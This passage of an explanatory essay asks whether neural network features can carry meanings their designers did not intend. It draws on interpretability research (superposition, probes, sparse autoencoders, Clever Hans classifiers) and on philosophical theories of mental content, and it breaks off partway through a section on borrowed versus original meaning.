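# Whether neural network features can acquire meanings their designers did not intend

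## Features, their labels and the question of what they mean

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through layers of simple arithmetic. An image classifier, for instance, takes in the brightness values of a photograph's pixels and puts out a score for each of its categories, which might include "horse", "car" and "train". It computes intermediate numbers along the way, often many thousands of them. In trained networks, researchers find that some of these numbers rise and fall with recognisable things in the picture, such as a curve, a patch of red or the head of a dog. They call such a pattern of activity a feature and usually give it a name. Naming a feature leaves open whether the name states what the pattern stands for, and whether the person who built the network has any special say in what it stands for.

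### How a network comes to have a horse feature

Suppose a riding school wants a camera that opens a gate when a horse stands in front of it, and an engineer builds a small image network for the job. The basic part of the network is the unit, or neuron, which multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that keeps positive sums as they are and turns negative ones into zero. The unit's output for a given picture is its activation. Say that unit 12 has an activation of about 9 for most photographs of horses and about 0 for most other photographs. People would call it the horse feature. The readout is the later part of the system that acts on this activation. In this example, it opens the gate whenever unit 12's activation goes above 5.

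Training sets the weights automatically, starting from random values. It repeatedly runs the network on photographs with known answers, measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. The engineer chooses the photographs, the measure of error and the layout of the network, but the patterns of activity result from training. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of networks, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". If the error depends only on the final answers, any pattern that produces right answers on the training photographs is good enough, no matter what in the photographs triggers it.

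In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) tested two classifiers on a public collection of 9,963 photographs in which about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag in the corner. One classifier, an older statistical model rather than a neural network, relied mainly on the tag to identify horses. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures considerably lowered its score for "horse", and pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed its answer from "car" to "horse". The other classifier, a neural network, responded to horse and rider, and removing the tag hardly changed its answer. However, its "aeroplane" answers depended partly on the plain blue strips added to make aeroplane pictures square. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) describes another neural network, trained on the same collection, in which the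 corner watermark did contribute strongly to "horse". These results show which parts of a picture affected the final answer, but not which internal units were responsible. They also show that a classifier can score well on a test while relying on something its designers did not intend.

### Units, directions and superposition

The unit in the gate example has one job, but units in real networks seldom do. Williams (2024), in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, quotes a well-known case from earlier work on image networks, in which a unit responds to furry legs, the shiny fronts of cars, and the eyes and whiskers of cats. Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things.

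This is why much research now looks at directions. The activations of a layer with *d* units form a list of *d* numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space of *d* dimensions. A direction is a fixed set of proportions across the units, say 0.8 of unit 12 and 0.6 of unit 30. To find out how strongly the present activity points that way, one multiplies each activation by its proportion and adds: activations of 5 and 10 give 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 10 = 10. A single unit is just the special case with a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else. If features are directions, the whole activity *h* of a layer is roughly a sum,

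*h* ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …,

where each φ is a direction and each α is the strength of that feature for the picture at hand. Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation that works in some settings and has known exceptions.

One explanation of polysemantic units is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this in a very small network. The network was trained to compress a list *x* of five quantities into two numbers, *h* = *Wx*, and then restore all five by computing *WᵀWx* + *b* and setting negative results to zero. When all five quantities were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each quantity was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network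 represented four of them in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

Features arranged in a regular pentagon interfere with one another. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31, so one quantity at full strength also registers as nearly a third of each neighbour. The constant *b* and the cut-off at zero can remove a false reading of that size. When both neighbours are present at once, the false reading doubles to 0.62, which is harder to remove, so the arrangement is useful only when most features are absent most of the time. For a version of the model in which all features matter equally, *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) shows that the directions can stay at right angles if there are no more represented features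 than dimensions, and must overlap if there are more. Large networks have room for many features that overlap only slightly, because the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

That demonstration used a toy model. For large language models, Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis, and they cite work in which polysemantic units appeared even though there were enough units for each feature to have its own. Whatever causes polysemanticity, unit 12 may have no single meaning even in a network that has a clear direction for horses.

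Researchers often use two tools to find such directions. A probe is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum, trained on a network's recorded activations to predict some property of the input, such as whether a photograph contains a horse. If the probe succeeds on photographs it wasn't trained on, that is evidence that the activations contain the information, but not that any later part of the network uses it.

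A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. Its training penalises inaccuracy and the use of many directions at once, but nobody specifies beforehand what the directions should stand for. The largest list that the AI company Anthropic made for its language model Claude 3 Sonnet had around 34 million entries, according to *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026), a critical replication of that work.

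### Carrier, meaning and label

Researchers define the word "feature" in different ways. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) defines it as a "human-interpretable input property" that the activations encode, so the horse feature would be a property of the photograph. Barez and colleagues define it as a geometric structure in the space of activations, which puts the horse feature inside the network. In *Position*, a paper on causal claims about networks, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) count any subspace as a feature, so separate evidence is needed to determine whether it means anything. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and tentatively chose a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a unit, though they admitted that this was slightly circular.

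*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) draws a philosophical distinction between the *vehicle* of a representation, the internal item that does the representing, and its *content*, the external condition it represents. Plainer words for these are the carrier and the meaning. In the gate network, the carrier is unit 12's activation, a number such as 9.1, and the meaning is *horse*, or whatever else that number stands for. The label is separate from both. It is the word "horse" that the engineer typed beside unit 12 in her code. The word "feature" is best kept for a carrier that somebody takes to stand for something.

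Without the distinction, ordinary statements become ambiguous. "The horse feature disappeared after further training" might mean that nothing in the network represents horses any longer, or only that a different direction now does. Barez and colleagues note that further training can rotate the direction that represents a feature, and that methods based on learned lists of directions cannot yet distinguish a rotated old feature from a new one. A researcher who counts directions will therefore report a new feature even though the network may already have represented the same thing before.

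Labels mislead in a different way. In a 1976 passage reproduced in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about programmers who call a piece of code "UNDERSTAND" and so persuade themselves that it understands. He advised them to call it "G0034" and see whether anyone still found the claim convincing. If the engineer renames unit 12 "G0034", the gate opens at the same moments as before, because the word plays no part in the computation. The word may have guided her choice of training photographs, but then the photographs shaped the unit, and they may fit more than one word.

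In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) give two conditions for labelling a unit correctly. They imagine a person who watches a network's units while turning a set of knobs, each of which changes one aspect of the scene. A unit can take a knob's name only if its activation stays the same whenever that knob is left alone, however the person turns the others. The unit's average activation must also steadily rise or steadily fall as the knob is turned up, because a scrambled scale would hold the same information in a form nobody could follow. Unit 12 would fail the first condition if it responded to both horses and source tags. Marconato and colleagues add that suitable names depend on the person, since "intraepithelial" may be indispensable to a doctor but gibberish to the patient. Some carriers may have no accurate short label in any human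 vocabulary, as Barez and colleagues explicitly acknowledge.

All this assumes that unit 12 has a definite meaning for the label to match. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes a naive view, on which an internal state means whatever regularly causes it, and rival theories that tie meaning to the state's function in a larger system. Working researchers tend to use a more practical criterion. Ronge and colleagues borrow one from Freiesleben, on which a part of a model represents a concept if it becomes active when the concept occurs in the input, and if manipulating the part changes the concept's role in the prediction. This test is sensible, but a unit that responds only to source tags would pass it for "horse" if every horse in the test photographs came with a tag.

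### Three ways for an intention to enter

An engineer can name a unit after a concept and train it to detect that concept. She labels every training photograph "horse" or "no horse" and adds a penalty whenever the output of unit 12 differs from the label. Concept bottleneck models, which must predict through a layer of units named after human concepts, typically train the whole layer this way. The network gets information about her intention only through the labels. If all the horse photographs and no others have a tag in the corner, a unit that detects the tag receives the same penalty as one that detects horses.

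A designer can specify how a network's units are used without specifying what they detect. Suppose a gate should open only for a horse with a rider. She writes a rule that opens it when units 12 and 13 are both active, calls them "horse" and "rider", and trains the network solely on whether the gate opens at the right times. Because the rule treats the two units alike, the gate opens at the same times if unit 12 responds to riders and unit 13 to horses. It also does so if unit 12 responds to mounted horses and unit 13 is always active. The training therefore does not favour the meanings she intended over either alternative.

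Finally, features are often not designed by anyone. An engineer trains an ordinary network on a task, and a researcher later runs a sparse autoencoder on it, looks at the inputs that activate each direction and writes a label. When there are millions of directions, a second language model writes the labels. Ronge and colleagues point out that these labels are based entirely on when a direction is active and ignore its effect on the output. The engineer intended only for the network to do the task, so such a direction has no intended meaning. The label is a researcher's guess at the meaning it does have, and calling that meaning "unintended" means only that nobody planned it.

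### What the question asks

"Can a feature acquire a meaning its designer did not intend?" combines several questions. One is whether a feature's meaning can differ from the intended one from the start. If a designer meant unit 12 to detect horses, but training on tagged photographs made it a tag detector, then it never stood for horses, and nothing about it changed afterwards.

Another question is whether a meaning can change later. Suppose unit 12 does stand for horses, and the riding school then moves the camera to a field of donkeys. Or suppose the engineer connects the unit to a feed dispenser meant for any large animal, or trains the network further on new pictures. Moving the camera changes nothing inside the system, adding the dispenser changes only the readout, and further training changes the weights. Whether the meaning has changed in each case depends on what fixes it. Someone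 who thinks the original training settles the meaning will say the donkeys make no difference, while someone who looks to present use may well say the dispenser does.

Another question is whether a feature's label can be wrong while its meaning stays the same. Suppose a researcher studies the twenty photographs that most strongly activate a direction and labels it "horse", then finds that zebras and donkeys activate it just as strongly. Correcting the label to "horse-like animal" does not change the network.

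These cases are easy to confuse because they all start with the same observation, that a feature labeled "horse" is active when there is no horse. Researchers need records of how the feature behaved when training ended to tell a change of meaning from an original mismatch. To tell either from a bad label, they need test pictures more varied than those that suggested the label. Even then, a feature that does stand for horses might simply misfire at a donkey in fog.

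## What makes an internal feature mean one thing rather than another

Calling an activation a misfire requires a view of what the feature stands for. If unit 12 stands for horses, its activation for the donkey in the fog was a mistake, but if it stands for horse-shaped things, the activation was correct. Philosophers have argued over such cases since the 1970s, mostly about brains, and they call an account of what determines an internal state's meaning a theory of content. The main theories differ over whether a feature's meaning depends on what it correlates with, how the rest of the system uses it, what training or evolution shaped it to do, how it relates to other features, or which interpretation makes most sense of the whole system.

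### Information and the disjunction problem

On the information account, a feature means whatever it carries information about. This is close to everyday practice, since researchers often work out what a feature means by looking at what makes it active. One can measure the information in bits:

*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*).

The information that an activation *h* carries about a property *Z*, such as whether a photograph shows a horse, is *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*), where *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about *Z* before one sees *h* and *H*(*Z* | *h*) is the uncertainty afterwards. If half the photographs show horses and unit 12 is active for exactly that half, its activation carries one bit about whether a photograph shows a horse, which removes all the uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives a cruder, causal version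 of this idea, in which a state R represents that an F is present if and only if the presence of an F causes every R.

Both versions run into the disjunction problem, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor put in its best-known form in 1984. (A disjunction is a statement joined by "or".) The alignment researcher John Wentworth and the philosopher Steve Petersen (2025), in *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a published dialogue, brought the problem to interpretability. In one of their examples, somebody sees a cow through a window at night and takes it for a horse. Applied to unit 12, the problem goes like this:

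1. Suppose that unit 12 means whatever makes it active.
2. Horses make it active. One dark evening, a cow makes it active too.
3. Cows at night are therefore among the things that make it active, so by step 1 they belong to its meaning. Unit 12 means "horse or cow at night".
4. A cow at night was standing in front of the camera, so the activation was correct.
5. The same reasoning covers any other apparent mistake. Each one adds an item to the meaning, and no activation can ever be wrong.

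Measuring the correlation more carefully makes the problem worse. Suppose that 100 test photographs include 40 of horses and 5 of cows at night, and that unit 12 is active for exactly those 45. Its activity then carries roughly 0.74 bits of information about whether a photograph shows a horse, and roughly 0.99 bits about whether it shows a horse or a cow at night. A researcher who chooses the meaning with the highest score will therefore choose "horse or cow at night", which counts the unit's five responses to cows as correct.

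The feature might also mean "horse-like pattern of pixels" rather than "horse". A horse affects the network only through reflected light and pixel values, and some triggering pattern of pixels is present at every activation, including the one for the cow. The feature therefore correlates better with horse-like patterns of pixels than with horses. One proposed remedy is to count only what activates the feature in normal conditions, such as daylight and a clear view, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* sets out three problems with this. The intermediate causes are still there in daylight. The feature might mean "horse in daylight" rather than "horse". And even if it does mean "horse" in daylight, that does not explain why it should keep the same meaning at night, when the mistakes happen.

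Fodor's own remedy was a condition called asymmetric dependence. Cows at night activate the feature only because horses do. If horses did not activate it, cows would not either, but horses would still activate it if cows did not. The condition gives the right answer for unit 12 if extra training could teach the network to ignore dark cows while still recognising horses, and if any change that destroyed its response to horses would also destroy its response to cows. But an engineer might edit the weights so that the unit ignored well-lit horses and kept responding to dark outlines. Whether the dependence runs in only one direction therefore varies with which changes to the network one considers.

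*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of ideas about representation across several fields, illustrates what correlation leaves out with the example of glasses whose prisms flip the image. A new wearer reaches left for an object on the right. It is natural to say that their visual system misrepresents where the object is, even though their internal states carry as much information about its position as anyone else's.

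Wentworth points out in the dialogue that this creates a problem for interpretability. Suppose a researcher found the direction that truly stands for horses in some network, but the network sometimes mistook cows for horses. To any method that only records when the direction is active, it would look polysemantic, as if it stood for both horses and cows, even though its activations on cows were just errors.

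### Use

The prism wearer's mistake shows up in what their hand does, which suggests looking at how a system uses a state. Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that, roughly, a state represents X when it drives further processing and behaviour directed at X. Researchers rely on this principle when they raise or lower a feature's activation and watch how the output changes. Unit 12 opens a gate for horses, so on this account it means "horse".

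Opening a gate suits a mule or a large cow as well as a horse, so the gate's movement does not show whether unit 12 means "horse" or "large animal". Chalmers notes that use theories often leave this kind of indeterminacy. A readout with more effects would narrow the possible meanings. If unit 12 also made the system order horse feed and look up the animal's owner in the stable register, "large animal" would fit its use badly.

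Specifying a feature's task helps determine what the feature means. People often see faces in electrical outlets, and Baker and colleagues suppose, for the sake of argument, that outlets and faces produce the same activity in a face-sensitive area of the brain. Judged by information alone, the area represents "face or outlet". If its task is to identify other people, its response to an outlet is an error. That conclusion depends on the assumption about the task, which itself needs a basis.

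A commenter on Wentworth and Petersen's dialogue proposed that a horse neuron's response to a cow at night is a mistake if and only if it leads the observer to predict badly, for instance about what a flashlight would reveal. On this view, the observer is objectively wrong if it confidently expects a horse and then sees a cow when the light comes on. If it instead gives equal odds to brown fur and to black-and-white patches, its neuron means something like "horse or cow at night".

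This lets one check for error without researching the feature's past. But it requires a system that makes predictions, and the gate network only opens a gate. The expectation must also be of a horse, rather than of a horse or a cow, so the disjunction problem returns for whatever state carries the expectation. The problem does not return if the system predicts something that one can compare directly with what happens next, as a language model does when it predicts the next piece of text. But Petersen observes that a language model that writes "the earth is flat" may be predicting its text very well, in which case it has made no mistake by that standard.

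### Function

In teleosemantics, a state's function, or purpose, determines what counts as an error. The heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood explains why animals with hearts survived and reproduced. The thumping noise does not explain this, so it is a by-product. A heart that stops still has the function of pumping, so one can say it has failed. Similarly, a feature can have the function of indicating horses and fail at it. Wentworth applies this idea to neural networks. If training optimised a direction to be active exactly when horses are present, the direction represents horses even if the optimisation was imperfect. To learn what the direction means, a researcher would have to ask what training optimised it for as well as what it does now. Wentworth does not claim that this approach is right, only that it addresses misrepresentation, which purely correlational methods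 do not.

The philosopher Fred Dretske reached a view of this kind by starting from information. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that carrying information is factive in his early work, meaning that nothing can carry the information that a horse is present unless one is. This rules out misrepresentation, so he later proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. He also raised a difficulty for this proposal, using ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets guide them towards magnetic north and so down into the low-oxygen sediment where they can live, but a bar magnet can draw them upwards, where they die. The magnets then misrepresent if their function is to indicate low-oxygen sediment, but not if it is to indicate magnetic north. Evolution favoured both functions, because the bacteria found the sediment by following the magnetic field.

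Later versions try to specify which of the candidates is the meaning. Ruth Millikan focuses on the consumer, the part of a system that responds to a state, much like the readout here. On her account, a state means the condition that had to hold for the consumer to do its job in the way that explains its past success. A frog darts its tongue at small, dark, moving things, which kept its ancestors alive because such things were often edible, so the state in the frog's brain means "frog food". For Karen Neander, the meaning depends on how the state arises. A state means whatever evolution or learning selected the system to respond to by producing that state. The frog's visual system cannot detect nutritional value, so it cannot have been selected for detecting it, and the state means "small, dark, moving thing". She rules out light and other intermediate causes because the system responds to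 them only as a means of responding to the object.

These theories give different answers in an imaginary case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Paul Pietroski. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation gives some of them a pleasant brain state caused by red things. Each morning these kimu climb a hill to see something red, and so they happen to escape the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because it helps them avoid the snorf. On Millikan's theory, the state means "space free of snorf", although a kimu may never have met a snorf and would readily approach a crowd of them around a red flag. On Neander's theory, it means "red". Millikan accepts what her theory implies here, while Pietroski finds it absurd.

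A unit that learned to detect the source tag on horse photographs is like the kimu. Tags activate it, but its activation counted as a success in training because the pictures contained horses. Millikan's theory would seem to make it a horse feature that misrepresents a tagged Ferrari, while Neander's would make it a tag feature that represents the Ferrari correctly. Most engineers would agree with Neander that such a unit never stood for horses. Her view also has a drawback, because it counts fewer activations as errors. It implies, for example, that a frog that snaps at a small, dark, moving pellet has not misrepresented anything.

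Nicholas Shea's version is the easiest to apply to networks. He looks for outcomes that a system produces across a range of inputs and conditions, and that natural selection, learning or their contribution to the system's survival has stabilised. An internal state represents something in the environment when its relation to that thing helps explain how the system produces those outcomes. Because learning counts, a network's states can represent things without an evolutionary history. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Shea holds that even Swampman, a chance duplicate of a person, with no past of its own, would acquire settled contents by learning from feedback.

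Even so, a training history may not single out one meaning. Another commenter on the dialogue asked how past selection could make a response to cows at night a malfunction if nobody's ancestors had ever seen a cow at night, since selection would never have acted against that response. Likewise, if the training photographs contain no cows at night, "horse" and "horse or cow at night" fit unit 12's history equally well. The commenter suggested looking at future selection instead, so that the response is a malfunction if later experience would eliminate it. That would make a feature's present meaning depend on what happens to it afterwards.

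A further comment raises an objection that applies to networks but not to hearts. Training usually penalises errors in a network's final answers, not in its individual units. With enough units in the right arrangement, a network could recognise objects perfectly even if each unit responded to a jumble of things, such as horses, cows at night, submarines and tarantula legs. It is then much clearer that the whole network has the function of detecting horses than that any part of it does. The objection is weaker for a unit that an engineer trained directly on horse labels.

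### Structure and interpretation

Williams and colleagues point to a family of theories that start from relations between features. On the structural account, a set of internal states represents a set of things if the two can be paired so that relations among the states mirror relations among the things. Each state means the thing it is paired with. A map works this way. The horse feature would mean "horse" because it is close to the donkey feature, further from the dog feature and a long way from the car feature, which matches how similar horses are, by some measure, to donkeys, dogs and cars. This leaves room for error, because the feature keeps its place among the others, and so its meaning, even when a cow activates it.

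A structural account does not guarantee a unique pairing between features and what they represent. In the toy network that Elhage and colleagues trained, the directions of five features formed a regular pentagon. Rotating the pentagon by a fifth of a turn, or flipping it over, leaves every angle between directions the same, so ten ways of matching the five directions to the five quantities fit the angles equally well. Large networks are less regular, so fewer alternatives would fit, but nothing in the account ensures that only one does. Dennis Stampe made a related point about resemblance in 1977: a photograph of Judy looks just as much like her identical twin, and it is a picture of Judy because she was in front of the camera. Structural accounts therefore tend to include conditions taken from rival accounts. Shea, for example, counts a correspondence only if the system can exploit it.

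On interpretive accounts, a feature means whatever the best overall reading of the system assigns to it, and no single relation has to fix that meaning. Chalmers traces this approach to Donald Davidson, who wanted to work out a person's beliefs, desires and meanings from behaviour, and to David Lewis, who let the interpreter use every physical fact about the person. For an artificial network, Chalmers would add the computational facts, including weights, activations and history, along with relevant facts about the environment. On this approach, unit 12 means "horse" if that makes the best sense of the photographs, the gate and the riding school together. Its response to the cow at night counts as an error because that gives a simpler account of the system than building an exception into the unit's meaning.

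But there may be no single best reading. "Horse or cow at night" is the better description for predicting when the gate will open, but a different one may be better for explaining why the gate exists. Petersen objects to any appeal to an interpreter, because the philosophical project was to explain how a state can be wrong "by its own lights", and an onlooker's standard doesn't explain that.

The philosopher Frances Egan is willing to do without such an explanation. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (Wu, 2026) describes her as holding that contents are posits that theorists make, not properties that internal states have in themselves. In a comment on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Egan wrote that no existing informational or teleological theory picks out contents as precise as the ones people normally assume. If she is right, the facts about unit 12 may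 not be enough to give it a meaning as exact as "horse".

### Three conditions for ascribing a meaning

Researchers who want to test a claim about a particular feature need something less contested. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes conditions that many philosophers accept and turns them into experiments. Let *h*(*D*) be the pattern of activations that part of a network produces over all the inputs of a task *D*. She proposes that this pattern represents a property *Z* if it meets three conditions:

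- **Information:** the pattern bears information about *Z*.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** it is possible, at least in principle, for an activation to misrepresent *Z* for some input.

A probe that succeeds on new inputs establishes Information. To test Use, an experimenter reduces the information that an activation carries about *Z*, leaves the activation otherwise unchanged, and checks whether the output gets worse. The first two steps are hard. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers decode the information, so Harding uses successful probes as stand-ins for those layers, preferring simple ones. The same activation may also carry information about several properties. In "The man with the children waves at us", an attempt to erase whether each noun is singular or plural might also damage what the network has encoded about the sentence's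 grammar.

The concept of misrepresentation is meant to explain failures. Harding imagines a language model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher who suspects that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. Harding counts an activation as incorrect if it leads the later part of the system to process the input as though it had a property that it lacks. A researcher can test for this by changing which property the later layers read from the activation. If a misrepresentation caused the wrong judgement, correcting it should fix the judgement.

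Critics have mainly attacked this condition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops it and objects to tying representation to a task, because a claim that holds only for one task explains less. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds the condition redundant for its own purposes. Chalmers thinks it is less a principle for determining content than a requirement that any good theory of content should meet. That seems right, because the condition rules out bare correlation as a theory but does not help to choose between "horse" and "donkey".

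The conditions also do not solve the disjunction problem. If *Z* is "horse or cow at night", a probe for *Z* will succeed, and erasing the information about *Z* will disrupt the gate. The cow is an error because of the task, which for Harding includes a measure of how good each output is. If opening the gate to a cow counts as a bad output, the activation behind it was incorrect. Harding openly stipulates the task so that she does not have to find one that is independent of human interpretation. She also notes that the choice of task is less obvious for a language model, which is trained in several stages with different objectives, than for a network trained to do one thing.

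Chalmers sorts interpretability methods by how much they rely on information and on use. Probing relies on information. Causal tracing relies almost entirely on use. It corrupts a network's activations, then restores them piece by piece to see which ones bring back the right answer. Each method is weak on its own. For example, researchers found where a language model seemed to store the "fact" that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and edited it so that the model placed the tower in Rome and gave travel advice to match. But the edited model did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", which suggests that the researchers had not found a robust representation of the fact.

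The evidence for what a feature means is stronger when the information it carries and the way the network uses it support the same interpretation. In a network trained on the board game Othello, probes could read the state of the board from the activations with an error rate of 1.7 per cent, according to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. When experimenters changed the pattern for a black tile on one square into the pattern for a white tile, the network made moves that suited a white tile. Chalmers says that information best explains the meaning of perceptual features such as edges, while use better explains the meaning of abstract ones such as addition or democracy, which do not cause activations in any simple way.

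### When only one thing changes

The accounts also disagree about whether a feature's meaning can change. Moving the camera to the donkey field changes only the inputs, and connecting unit 12 to the feed dispenser instead of the gate changes only the readout. Two networks with identical weights, inputs and readouts would differ only in history if one had been trained to detect horses and the other to detect source tags.

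| Account | Can new inputs alone change the meaning? | Can a new readout alone change it? | Can a different history alone make it different? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Yes, if present correlations count; no, if only those in training do | No | Only if correlations in training count |
| Use | No | Yes | No |
| Teleosemantics | Not until new selection or learning takes place | Not until new selection or learning takes place | Yes |
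| Structure | Only if the relations that the features mirror change | Only if the account counts just the relations that the readout exploits | No |
| Interpretation | Yes, if another reading now fits better | Yes, if another reading now fits better | Only if the interpreter takes history into account |

Teleosemantics stands out in the last column. According to *the dilemma of ahistorical teleosemantics* (2023), the overwhelming majority of its supporters ground functions in a trait's history. Some philosophers hold that the relevant history is recent selection, which is why a penguin's flippers no longer have the function of flight. On that view, unit 12 could still mean "horse" on its first day among the donkeys and come to mean something else after further training rewarded the network for letting donkeys through.

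## Whether a designer's intention settles what a feature means

If unit 12's meaning depends on what the unit is for, the engineer who built the network seems the obvious person to ask. People find out what an unfamiliar kitchen gadget is for by asking the manufacturer, and a neural network is a manufactured thing too. One can set the thought out as an argument:

1. The parts of an artefact have the functions that its maker gave them.
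2. What a part of an artefact means follows from its function.
3. A feature is part of an artefact, and the network's designer is its maker.
4. So a feature means what the designer intended it to mean.

The argument works well for some things inside computers. If the engineer adds a column called "height" to the riding school's register of horses, its numbers stand for heights because she set it up for that purpose and the staff fill it in accordingly. If somebody types 61 hands instead of 16, the entry is a wrong height, not a correct record of something else. But nobody types in the values of unit 12. The network computes them using weights learned in training, so the staff cannot keep them in line with the engineer's plan through careful data entry.

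### Whether makers fix functions

Neander explains the frog's visual states by natural selection, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that a designer gives an artefact its function at once, by choosing it for an effect the designer believes or hopes it will have. Someone who bangs in a nail with the heel of her shoe gives the heel that function. By this standard, the engineer's hope that unit 12 will detect horses is enough to make detecting horses its function.

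Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, rejects this view and points to makers who were wrong about their own inventions. Thomas Edison expected people to use his 1877 phonograph for dictation, talking books for the blind and recording the last words of the dying. Playing music was almost an afterthought, and he resisted it for years. Drivers now use a car's cigarette lighter socket mainly to power gadgets. Eaton adds that a maker's goals help cause an object to exist, but that it would take something like magic to deposit them in the object. The examples are more persuasive than the remark about magic, because people's attitudes can give an object a function without entering it. John Searle points out that a coin is money because people collectively accept it as money.

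Present use does not settle function either. Eaton cites a survey in which only one paper clip in ten ever held papers together, yet holding papers is still what paper clips are for. If a thing's function were whatever it does, a broken thing would have no function, and it would be hard to say what a repair restores. Eaton instead bases function on a history of selection, so that a thing's function is the performance for which people kept reproducing things of that kind. Breeders first selected basset hounds for long ears because the ears trap scent near the ground. Few owners now hunt with the dogs. Breeders keep the ears long because people find them endearing, so the ears have a new function even though their shape has not changed.

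A history of selection can't give a function to something new. The first can opener had no ancestors, and if it failed to open cans, it had no record of success either. Some philosophers accept that a failed prototype has no function. Millikan avoids this conclusion by arguing that intentions have the function of bringing about whatever they aim at. A device made to open cans inherits that function from its maker's intention, even if it can't open them.

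Someone who thinks the designer's intention settles what a feature means could use Millikan's idea that a thing can have a function it fails to perform. If an engineer uses horse labels to train unit 12 to detect horses, but the photographs lead it to detect tags instead, this person would call it a failed horse detector. That description is reasonable for deciding whether to accept the engineer's work, but it doesn't help predict when unit 12 will be active, just as knowing the purpose of a failed can opener doesn't help predict what it will do to a can.

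### The drinks machine in Panama

Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, examines the link between function and meaning with a much simpler machine, the device that checks coins in a US drinks machine. He calls it a two-bitser, after the American slang for 25 cents. When someone inserts a genuine quarter, the device goes into a state he calls Q and accepts the coin. It is natural to say that Q means "US quarter here now". Some slugs (worthless metal discs) also put the device into Q, and it sometimes rejects a real quarter.

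Dennett holds that only the shared intention of the device's designers, builders, owners and users makes it a quarter detector rather than a detector of quarters and slugs. Physics alone does not make accepting a slug a mistake, because the same laws explain why quarters and well-made slugs both cause Q. In this example, meaning follows from function, but the designer is only one of several people whose purposes count.

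Now somebody installs the machine in Panama. American mints struck the Panamanian quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters, and standard vending machines cannot tell the two coins apart. Dennett goes through what the accepting state would then mean:

| Where the machine is | Coin | What the accepting state means | Is accepting the coin an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | US quarter | "US quarter here now" | No |
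| United States | Slug or quarter-balboa | "US quarter here now" | Yes |
| Panama, where a local firm chose it to take quarter-balboas | The first quarter-balboa | "Quarter-balboa here now" | No |
| Panama, where a local firm chose it to take quarter-balboas | US quarter | "Quarter-balboa here now" | Yes |
| Panama, where it arrived by mistake | The first quarter-balboa | Nothing | There is no standard yet |
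| Panama, after local people notice that it works and adopt it | A later quarter-balboa | "Quarter-balboa here now" | No |

The meaning of the machine's first acceptance of a quarter-balboa in Panama depends on whether somebody there, such as the holder of the local Pepsi-Cola franchise, chose the machine because it could detect quarter-balboas. Dennett does not think that a counter still showing the 1,435,792 coins the machine took in the United States would make that first acceptance a mistake. The designer's original intention and the inner mechanism are the same in every row of the table.

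The view that the machine still means "US quarter" has implausible consequences, although nothing inside the device rules it out. It implies that the machine is wrong every time it gives a paying customer the right drink, and that its Panamanian owners would improve it by making it reject their own currency.

Dennett does not claim that his answers uncover hidden facts about the machine. He imagines someone who sets out to make a pocket watch and produces a useless watch that is a superb paperweight. Saying that it is really a watch only reports what its maker had in mind. The franchise holder's choice is also just another event in a machine's history, and the franchise holder may be foolish. Dennett concludes that when more than one interpretation of a thing's function has good support, no deeper fact settles what the function is or, therefore, what the thing's states mean.

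### Borrowed and original meaning

When Dennett raised a similar example with Fodor, Fodor replied that it was irrelevant because Searle was right about artefacts. On Searle's view, an artefact has only derived intentionality, or borrowed meaning. An encyclopedia is about its subjects only because people wrote it and use it that way. A computer that answers questions using the encyclopedia's text is still a tool, and its meaning is still borrowed. A mind, by contrast, has original meaning, so a person's thought about a horse is about a horse whether or not anyone else uses or interprets it.

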